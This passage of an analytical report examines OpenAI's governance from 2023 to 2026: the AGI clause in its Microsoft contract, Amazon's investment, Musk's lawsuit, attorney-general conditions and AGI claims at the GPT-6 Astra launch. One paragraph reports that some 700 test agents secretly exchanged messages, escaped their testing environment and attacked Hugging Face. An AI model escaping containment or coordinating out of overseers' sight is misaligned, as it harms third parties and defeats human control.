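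The most basic objection to using the framework is that it measures something different from the Charter's definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The Charter's definition is closer to this than to their definition of AGI. A system without a body could score 100 on the framework and still be unable to do much of the economy's paid work.

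In August 2026 the framework's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, neither of which was by then a leading model. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the framework, gave a forecast in Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). He put the chance that a system would score at least 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this. If he is right, a panel using a pass mark of 95 would probably have had to rule before Microsoft's research rights expired at the end of 2030. The AGI condition was therefore a real commercial risk for Microsoft, even if its leaders thought AGI was further away.

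### Amazon's investment and the statement of February 2026

Nobody declared AGI in the months after the agreement, but Microsoft's exclusivity until AGI soon became awkward for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment on 27 February 2026. SoftBank and Nvidia were to put in $30 billion each and Amazon $50 billion. Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing, planned to offer its customers a new service that ran on OpenAI's models.

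The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that their October terms still applied. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and "the process for determining if it has been achieved" had not changed. This confirmed that the contract contained a definition, which OpenAI had not mentioned when it announced the panel. The companies did not disclose the definition.

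The statement also divided the business between the two cloud companies. Azure would remain the only host for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which a program sends a request and gets an answer, and the connection then ends. Amazon would offer a "stateful" service, which would keep a record of earlier work and let AI agents act over longer periods. Any stateless requests from the Amazon partnership would still run on Azure, and Microsoft would still receive a share of OpenAI's revenue from other cloud providers.

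Amazon's terms are a useful comparison with the AGI clause because part of the contract is public. Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". *Equity Commitment* (2026), which Amazon filed with the SEC, allows it to invest the $35 billion at any time but obliges it to do so if OpenAI prepares to list its shares on a stock market. Amazon blacked out the definition of one other event that would have forced it to pay.

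The listing condition has all the parts that a contractual trigger needs. OpenAI must first file a confidential registration with the SEC, then notify Amazon at least six weeks before it expects to list. Amazon must buy the remaining shares four weeks after that notice or five business days after OpenAI files publicly, whichever is later. Even opposing lawyers would work out the same date from these terms, because no one has to judge what counts as a stock market listing. The Delaware Court of Chancery hears disputes without a jury, and either side can ask it to order the other to meet its obligations. The commitment expires at the end of 2028.

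OpenAI no longer wanted AGI to end its commercial agreements. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* quotes Altman as telling CNBC that day, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." In 2019 OpenAI had presented that kind of limit as a way to protect its mission, but by 2026 it was raising money from companies that wanted to know how long their rights would last.

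The February statement did not settle matters with Microsoft. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises Financial Times reports that Microsoft had considered legal action over whether the Amazon deal breached its contract with OpenAI. If so, Microsoft and OpenAI came close to a court fight over which company's computers a customer could use, and AGI was not part of the dispute.

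### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Two months after confirming their terms in the joint statement, the companies changed them. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same short announcement on 27 April, citing "flexibility, certainty" and simplicity. Microsoft would stay OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products would normally appear first on Azure, but OpenAI could sell all of them through any cloud provider. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so the amendment formally allowed it to sell its full range there. Microsoft also stopped paying a share of its revenue to OpenAI.

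| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 | Does AGI still affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive | Apparently not |
| Hosting of the API | Only on Azure until AGI | On any cloud | No |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap | No |
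| Research IP | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Compute thresholds for Microsoft | Until someone declares AGI | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Expert panel | Verifies any declaration of AGI | Not mentioned | Unknown |

OpenAI negotiated an end to the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence and the right to sell through Microsoft's competitors. It could otherwise have obtained these changes only by building AGI and convincing the panel that it had done so. In return, OpenAI gave up the chance that AGI would end its payments early, and agreed to continue them through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

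The cap on total payments makes this trade fairer than it may seem. In the invented example, OpenAI owes $10 billion a year. If there were a one-in-five chance at the start of each year from 2027 to 2030 that the panel would verify AGI and end the payments, Microsoft would have an 80% chance of receiving the first year's money, 64% for the second, 51% for the third and 41% for the fourth. Its expected income would be about $24 billion, compared with $40 billion if OpenAI paid for all four years. Microsoft should then accept any guaranteed total above $24 billion, and OpenAI might prefer a fixed sum of that size to the risk of paying the full amount. Neither company has published the real cap, so outsiders can't tell which got the better deal.

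Both companies also avoided a dispute that would have been expensive and embarrassing. If OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft would have had to argue before a panel that its most important partner's best product fell short of AGI, while continuing to sell it. OpenAI would have had to argue that its system outperformed people at most work, or met whatever other standard the contract set, while regulators and its own employees were listening.

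The change helped OpenAI raise money almost at once. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to invest the full $50 billion only after the April renegotiation. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports that Amazon had paid in full by the end of July, without waiting for the listing, and owned about 5% of the company.

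### Whether the AGI clause ended

Journalists quickly concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Field's (2026) report for The Verge was titled *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. Willison was more cautious, writing that "as far as I can tell" the phrase about technology progress meant the clause was dead.

The payments clearly no longer depend on AGI. "Technology progress" can hardly mean anything except AGI, because the term it appears in replaces a revenue share that was to last until AGI. Exclusivity no longer depends on AGI either, because Microsoft no longer has it. The licence to models and products almost certainly covers AGI, since the October terms included models built after AGI and nothing in the April announcement removes them.

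The announcement never uses the term AGI or mentions research IP, and its phrase about technology progress applies only to the revenue share. An amendment normally leaves in force any terms it doesn't address. On that reading, Microsoft would still lose access to OpenAI's confidential methods if the panel verified AGI before the end of 2030, and the panel would still exist for that purpose.

The companies' stated aims, however, suggest that they removed the AGI condition completely. They wanted a simpler and more predictable agreement, and it would be odd to keep an expert panel, with its unresolved problems, just to decide when Microsoft's access to research methods ended, when a fixed date would have been much easier. The best evidence for complete removal is a later remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract. He should know, but a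 brief remark by one party is weaker evidence than the contract's text, and it does not show whether Microsoft kept its research rights until a fixed date or gave them up.

The answer matters more now that Microsoft can build AGI itself. Before October 2025 it was barred from pursuing AGI, so it had limited use for OpenAI's training methods beyond adapting the models it sold. Now those methods could save it years of work. If the old condition survives, OpenAI can still end its competitor's access to them by declaring AGI and persuading the panel to agree. If Microsoft gave up its research rights in April, OpenAI gained considerably more from the amendment than either company announced.

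## 2023 to 2026: attempts to enforce OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's mission has no business partner to defend it, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI could each go to court over their contract or agree to change it. Between 2023 and 2026, the nonprofit's directors, a former donor and two state attorneys general all used the legal means they had to influence how OpenAI pursued its mission.

### The board's dismissal of Sam Altman

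On 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, four of the nonprofit's six directors, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples.

The law allowed OpenAI's directors to dismiss its chief executive. A Delaware board can normally do so without proving misconduct, and these directors owed their duty to a charitable mission. The dismissal put at risk a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Directors of an ordinary company would have had to answer to stockholders for that, but OpenAI's directors could treat it as secondary because investors and employees had signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns.

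The directors apparently thought they could let the company fail. In a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, more than 700 of about 770 employees complained that the board had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". This reading of the Charter is defensible, because OpenAI promised in it to work for a good outcome from AGI, not to keep itself alive. But closing the company would have helped only if it removed a danger. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and they would probably have built the same systems there without a charity controlling the work. Closing the company was the directors' strongest power, but using it might have made things worse by their own standard.

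The directors also had few allies, because the humanity they were supposed to serve had no way to take their side, while employees, investors and Microsoft all stood to lose money and could act within hours. The directors' silence about their reasons made it harder to win support. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures, but employees knew neither of these reasons when they had to choose a side.

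Altman returned within five days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if the board tried to stop a dangerous system. Trust still matters to the mission, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether the company has built AGI or whether it is safe.

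### Musk's founding agreement and GPT-4

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in early 2024, about three months after Altman's return. He claimed that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015, under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for humanity's benefit and kept its technology open unless safety required otherwise.

No signed document set out these terms. Musk inferred them from the founders' emails, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and his own donations, which he said he made in reliance on the agreement. OpenAI replied that there was no such agreement. The emails support Musk's account of the general aim but weaken his claim about openness, since he had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science. The certificate also promised open-source technology only "when applicable".

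Musk also asked the court to declare that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He cited its exam results, including a score around the 90th percentile on the bar exam for US lawyers, and a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers suggested that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Under the licence, OpenAI's board decided whether a model was AGI. Musk argued that the board could no longer decide this independently, because Altman and Microsoft had influenced the choice of new directors after the crisis.

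Musk's complaint about the board was stronger than his evidence that GPT-4 was AGI. The Charter defines AGI by the work it can do, and a model that passes a bar exam may still be unable to run a case for a client. By any reasonable measure, GPT-4 could not outperform people at most economically valuable work in 2024. Musk was also not a party to the Microsoft contract, so he needed the disputed Founding Agreement to give him any say over its terms. If he had won, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the model behind many of its new products, and a judge would have made the first legal finding that AGI existed.

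No court ruled on the question. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He filed a new one in federal court that August.

### The trial in Oakland

The federal trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury.

One claim was breach of charitable trust. A recipient who accepts money given for a particular charitable purpose has to use it for that purpose, and Musk argued that this applied to the roughly $38 million he had donated. The other claim was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Microsoft was accused only of aiding the breach of trust, as OpenAI (2026) noted in an April court filing. Neither claim required the jurors to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI.

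OpenAI (2025) had asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to reject the trust claim without a trial. It argued that no charitable trust existed and that Musk lacked standing (the legal right to bring the claim). The claim went to trial, where OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk's donations had no conditions attached (The Decoder, 2026). If so, only the general purpose in OpenAI's certificate governed the money, and state officials are mainly responsible for enforcing that purpose.

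Much of the argument about AGI concerned Musk's sincerity. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that in closing arguments, a lawyer for OpenAI asked why Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, as a for-profit if he really believed AGI had to come from a nonprofit, open-source organisation. The question was probably effective with a jury, but it has little bearing on what OpenAI promised, because even a hypocritical donor can have attached conditions to a gift.

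OpenAI's lawyer also argued that any trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing, and that he had not proved a violation before then. This argument would be strongest if OpenAI had spent all his money by 2020, because a charity must normally respect the terms of a gift even after the donor stops giving. The defence pointed out that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate to remove the open-source language, which KTVU dates to 2022. Such an amendment can change a nonprofit's future work, but it doesn't automatically free earlier donations from the purposes they were given for.

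The jurors never had to weigh these arguments. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was whether Musk had sued in time, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to sue and filed in August 2024, so the cut-off was August 2021. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jury found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 and unanimously concluded that he had sued too late.

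The verdict was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed both claims as "untimely" (Fortune, 2026). She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

OpenAI therefore won without any ruling that it had kept to its mission. Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether its leaders had enriched themselves unfairly. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not reach the questions of whether Microsoft had helped with a breach and whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should have barred him from suing. The verdict also leaves open whether other donors could enforce the mission if they sued sooner.

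Time limits make it hard to sue over a mission that changes gradually. OpenAI went from a pure nonprofit to a company with no cap on investors' returns in several steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in full control. One who waits until the overall change is obvious may find that the three-year limit started running at an early step. In OpenAI's favor, investors and employees committed money and years of work while Musk did nothing, and time limits exist partly to protect people in their position.

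Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He had sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be hard to win. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as what Musk knew in 2021. Even if he won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial, not a ruling on the mission.

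### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general do not have to prove that a donor attached conditions to a gift, and California law gives its attorney general ten years, not three, to sue over a charitable trust. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

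Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC). Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the plan in parallel for about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

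Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and funded causes such as health and education. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI conceded the most important point the next month, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, gave herself and Bonta much of the credit for the change. Ten days after the announcement, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions".

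The two officials agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. The campaign Not For Private Gain compared the result with the earlier structure and with OpenAI's first proposal:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Who controls the for-profit's board? | The nonprofit managed the company itself | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The nonprofit alone appoints directors, but other shareholders can help to remove them |
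| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | Only through its powers over directors and safety |
| Can the attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | Hardly at all | Yes, through the nonprofit and the agreed conditions |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the PBC's directors. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation's initial 26% stake counts in such a vote, investors and employees would need about 90% of the remaining shares to remove a director without the Foundation's support. They are unlikely to get that many votes except in an emergency like the one in November 2023, when nearly everyone with a stake in OpenAI wanted the same thing.

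The most important condition is that the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. On everything else they balance the two, as directors of any PBC do. Releasing a model that is good at breaking into computers clearly falls under the strict rule. Lobbying against a safety law may not, and it is hard to say which rule covers moving computing power from safety research to a new product. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

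The strict rule also leaves more room for commercial reasoning than it seems to. A director may sincerely believe that OpenAI must earn a lot of money to build AGI, and must build AGI to ensure it benefits everyone. That director could approve a risky but profitable release for the sake of the mission alone. The rule stops directors from treating investors' returns as a goal, but they can still seek revenue as a means to the mission. A court would struggle to determine from meeting minutes which of these the directors were doing.

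The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has firmer powers. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and a contract gives it the right to approve or reject the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and gets the same information as its directors. The September 2024 document that defines the committee's authority is not public.

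The agreement with the California Attorney General includes several more protections for the nonprofit:

- The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that can vote for directors.
- It must give the Foundation the research, models and staff it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
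- It must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the PBC's mission.

The last condition gives the attorney general advance notice of such a change but no power to veto it. To stop the change, the attorney general would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Most of the Foundation's rights also last only as long as it holds its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. That board is largely the same as the PBC's, so many of these protections depend on directors restraining themselves.

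Unlike the old terms with Microsoft, none of these conditions depends on AGI being achieved. The agreement with California uses the term AGI without defining it but covers risks from "AI and of AGI", so OpenAI cannot escape its duties by arguing that a system is not yet AGI. In return, the public lost the earlier promise that AGI would belong to the nonprofit to govern. Not For Private Gain called that "a poignant loss", though it accepted that the promise would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

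### The mission's wording in the certificate and the tax filings

Delaware approved the certificate of incorporation for OpenAI's new for-profit company on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The certificate's third article identifies the public benefit that directors must pursue as the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company cannot remove this reference to AGI without the Foundation's consent.

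Jennings described the mission more fully, with the phrase "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". She also traced the mission to 2015, although OpenAI's original certificate did not mention AGI.

The nonprofit must also summarise its mission each year in a tax return that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) makes public. The summary has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the returns for 2016 to 2024:

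| Tax year | Change in the mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The first version. OpenAI wants to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to help the world build safe AI, and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share plans openly and to build AI as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
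| 2021 | OpenAI will build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity", not just act in the way most likely to do so. It will develop and "responsibly deploy" safe AI itself, where it had earlier wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with one sentence: the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

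The removal of "safely" drew the most attention. Fortune (2026) reported that the word had been in every earlier filing, but Willison compared the filings and found it only in those for 2022 and 2023. Returns before 2022 referred to safe AI in other words, so the 2024 return was the first not to mention safety. OpenAI released that return in November 2025, just after the restructuring, so the restructuring appeared to have caused the change.

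The deletion is poor evidence that OpenAI's legal duties on safety became weaker. The new sentence matches the mission in the Charter, which OpenAI had published more than six years earlier, and the conditions OpenAI had just accepted were far more specific than the deleted adverb. OpenAI also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every return since 2016. This change was arguably more significant, because the phrase no longer described an organisation whose main asset was a stake in a for-profit company. Alnoor Ebrahim points out in an article for The Fletcher School that, outside safety and security, the board now decides how to weigh competing interests and what to report about the benefits and harms of OpenAI's work.

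### The first year under the conditions

When the attorneys general announced their terms, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since given some evidence at Musk's trial. He testified that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. His testimony did not establish how long the delays lasted or how much they cost the company, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has made a decision that really hurt it.

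On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

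Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The incident is good evidence of weak supervision but not of a forbidden motive, since staff can underestimate a danger without thinking about investors. The committee's best-known power, halting a model's release, could not have prevented the damage, because these models did it while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee's wider authority over "model development" should cover such tests, but it can use that authority only if someone tells it what is happening. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

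On 9 September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, dismissed this as the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board.

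Some directors also have other financial interests. The same critics point to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold shares. In a letter publicised by Economic Security Project, a coalition told Bonta that evidence from Musk's trial suggested OpenAI's leaders had considered its structure in terms of personal gain. That evidence may matter more to Bonta than it did to the jury, because he agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that the company had disclosed all material facts, and he reserved all his rights.

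*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three, whatever their legal structures, choose money over mission when the two conflict. Kolter's delays are a small exception, and the attorneys general forced OpenAI to abandon its first plan. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the conditions OpenAI accepted, however, the nonprofit is supposed to check that the PBC ensures safety.

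## Since April 2026: AGI in OpenAI's principles and public claims

On 26 April 2026, Sam Altman published a new statement of OpenAI's principles. It kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but used the term "AGI" only twice, compared with about a dozen times in the shorter 2018 Charter. The next day, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue regardless of AGI. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought the company had reached AGI.

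### The five principles

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists five:

1. **Democratization.** OpenAI will resist the concentration of power in a few hands. Democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI.
2. **Empowerment.** People should have wide freedom to use AI for their own goals, within limits that prevent serious harm.
3. **Universal prosperity.** Cheap and plentiful AI should help to give everyone an excellent life, though governments may need new economic models to share the gains.
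4. **Resilience.** OpenAI will work with governments, other companies and society on new risks, such as models that make it easier to create a pathogen.
5. **Adaptability.** OpenAI will change its positions as it learns more.

In the Charter, OpenAI mostly described what it would do before and after a single event, the arrival of AGI, while the new principles are about a technology that people already use. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) makes this comparison and suggests that the promise to resist concentrated power may be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation. That may explain why the promise now comes first, but OpenAI had already made a similar promise in the Charter.

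Altman does not define AGI. He writes that OpenAI wants to give "truly general AI" to as many people as possible, and warns against a future in which a few companies control "superintelligence", but he does not explain how either term differs from AGI.

He also leaves out the stop-and-assist commitment. The closest passage is under "Resilience", where he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the Charter's promise in that OpenAI might pause even when it is ahead. But it is a prediction rather than a commitment, and unlike the Charter, it doesn't suggest a trigger.

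Under "Adaptability", Altman promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He says, for example, that OpenAI might one day give users less freedom in order to make society more resilient. The pledge is useful because critics can judge later changes against it. It is less convincing because Altman never mentions the Charter or explains why the new principles leave out the Charter's definition of AGI and its promise to help a rival.

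### Which document governs

The certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's public benefit corporation ranks above the Charter and the principles in Altman's post. It names the AGI mission as the public benefit that directors must pursue. The Charter also has some official standing, because OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires the company to publish it. No known agreement requires OpenAI to keep Altman's post online or follow it. If the post and the Charter conflict, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the post had replaced the Charter.

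The texts rarely conflict openly, though, because the post doesn't mention the Charter's most demanding promise, which is to help a rival. The omission does not cancel that commitment, but it can affect what the company prepares for. Altman introduces the five principles as the ones "that guide our work", and an employee who took him at his word would have no reason to plan for helping a competitor.

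The missing definition matters more for the law. The certificate refers to AGI, so a court deciding whether directors had neglected the public benefit might need to know what the term means. The Charter is the obvious source, since OpenAI has agreed to keep publishing it. If OpenAI no longer accepts the Charter's definition, its directors are legally required to pursue a mission whose central term has no settled meaning.

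### A "personal AGI" for everyone

OpenAI's leaders used the term more freely in June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set three goals for the company: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028.

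They also divided OpenAI's history into three phases. In the first it did research towards AGI, and in the second it became a product company while continuing that research. In the third, which they said was now beginning, the main question is how to make advanced AI abundant, affordable, safe and easy to use. This puts more emphasis on distributing AGI than on preparing for its arrival.

In 2023 Altman told Congress that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern, whereas now he wanted every person to have one. Both are ways of stopping a few people from controlling AGI, but they rely on different safeguards. The nonprofit's directors could refuse to release a dangerous system, while safety under the new plan depends more on billions of users having roughly equal systems and on OpenAI's controls working for all of them. Altman and Pachocki also wanted an international organisation that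 could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when necessary.

A "personal AGI" would be a strange product under the Charter's definition. If it outperformed its owner at most paid work, the owner might have little work left to sell and would depend on what the system could earn in competition with billions of others. Altman and Pachocki wrote that they did not want to automate everything, and that people would still decide what is worth doing. By "personal AGI" they probably meant a very capable assistant, which is closer to how most people would understand the phrase.

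### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He also told reporters that if people later looked for the moment AGI arrived, "it might be about this model".

His other remarks that day ranged from cautious to confident. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report by The New Stack, a technology news site, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which he was more direct, saying "I think we're there" but leaving readers to decide for themselves.

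OpenAI did not make the claim officially. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) presents it as Brockman's personal view, and the company's launch post describes the model's abilities at length without calling it AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

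That answer is right about the payments to Microsoft, but AGI is more than a spiritual concept, because the term still appears in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and in its agreement with California. Neither document requires anyone to determine that AGI has arrived, so Brockman could make his claim without triggering anything.

Altman had already moved away from the term AGI. Fortune (2025) found this striking because talk of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars. According to Windows Central, he later said of AGI on the Big Technology Podcast that "we never defined that", and suggested that it might have arrived without anyone noticing. But the first sentence of OpenAI's Charter defines AGI. Altman may have meant that the industry never agreed on a definition, which is true, but if he forgot or disregarded his own company's definition, he is unlikely to apply it strictly.

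Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it that way. He also thought the announcement was flippant because it wrongly suggested that the world would change overnight. The timing supports part of his argument. While the contract still made AGI a condition, any such remark by OpenAI's president could have become evidence in a dispute worth billions of dollars. By September the president could make the remark without any known risk, which is also a reason to give it less weight.

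### Astra and the Charter's definition

Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) compares the launch with the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Even allowing for the definition's ambiguities, the public evidence from 2026 does not show that Astra meets it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. At the launch, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it booked a tennis court.

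It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra had effectively matched human performance on it. Franzen notes that OpenAI used its own software around the model, which makes the score hard to compare with those of other models. In August the chipmaker Nvidia had reported scoring 100% on the public part of the test by improving the system around the model. Learning new puzzles quickly is closer to a cognitive definition of AGI than to the Charter's, which is about work.

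Astra's autonomy is harder to assess. It can work for long periods, fill in routine gaps in its instructions and keep working while it waits for an answer. OpenAI designed it to leave consequential decisions to the user, and separate monitoring systems can stop it if it seems to exceed its authority. These restrictions are partly safety choices rather than limits on what Astra could do alone. Still, OpenAI's launch presentation described people directing the work at a higher level, which falls short of a system that replaces them.

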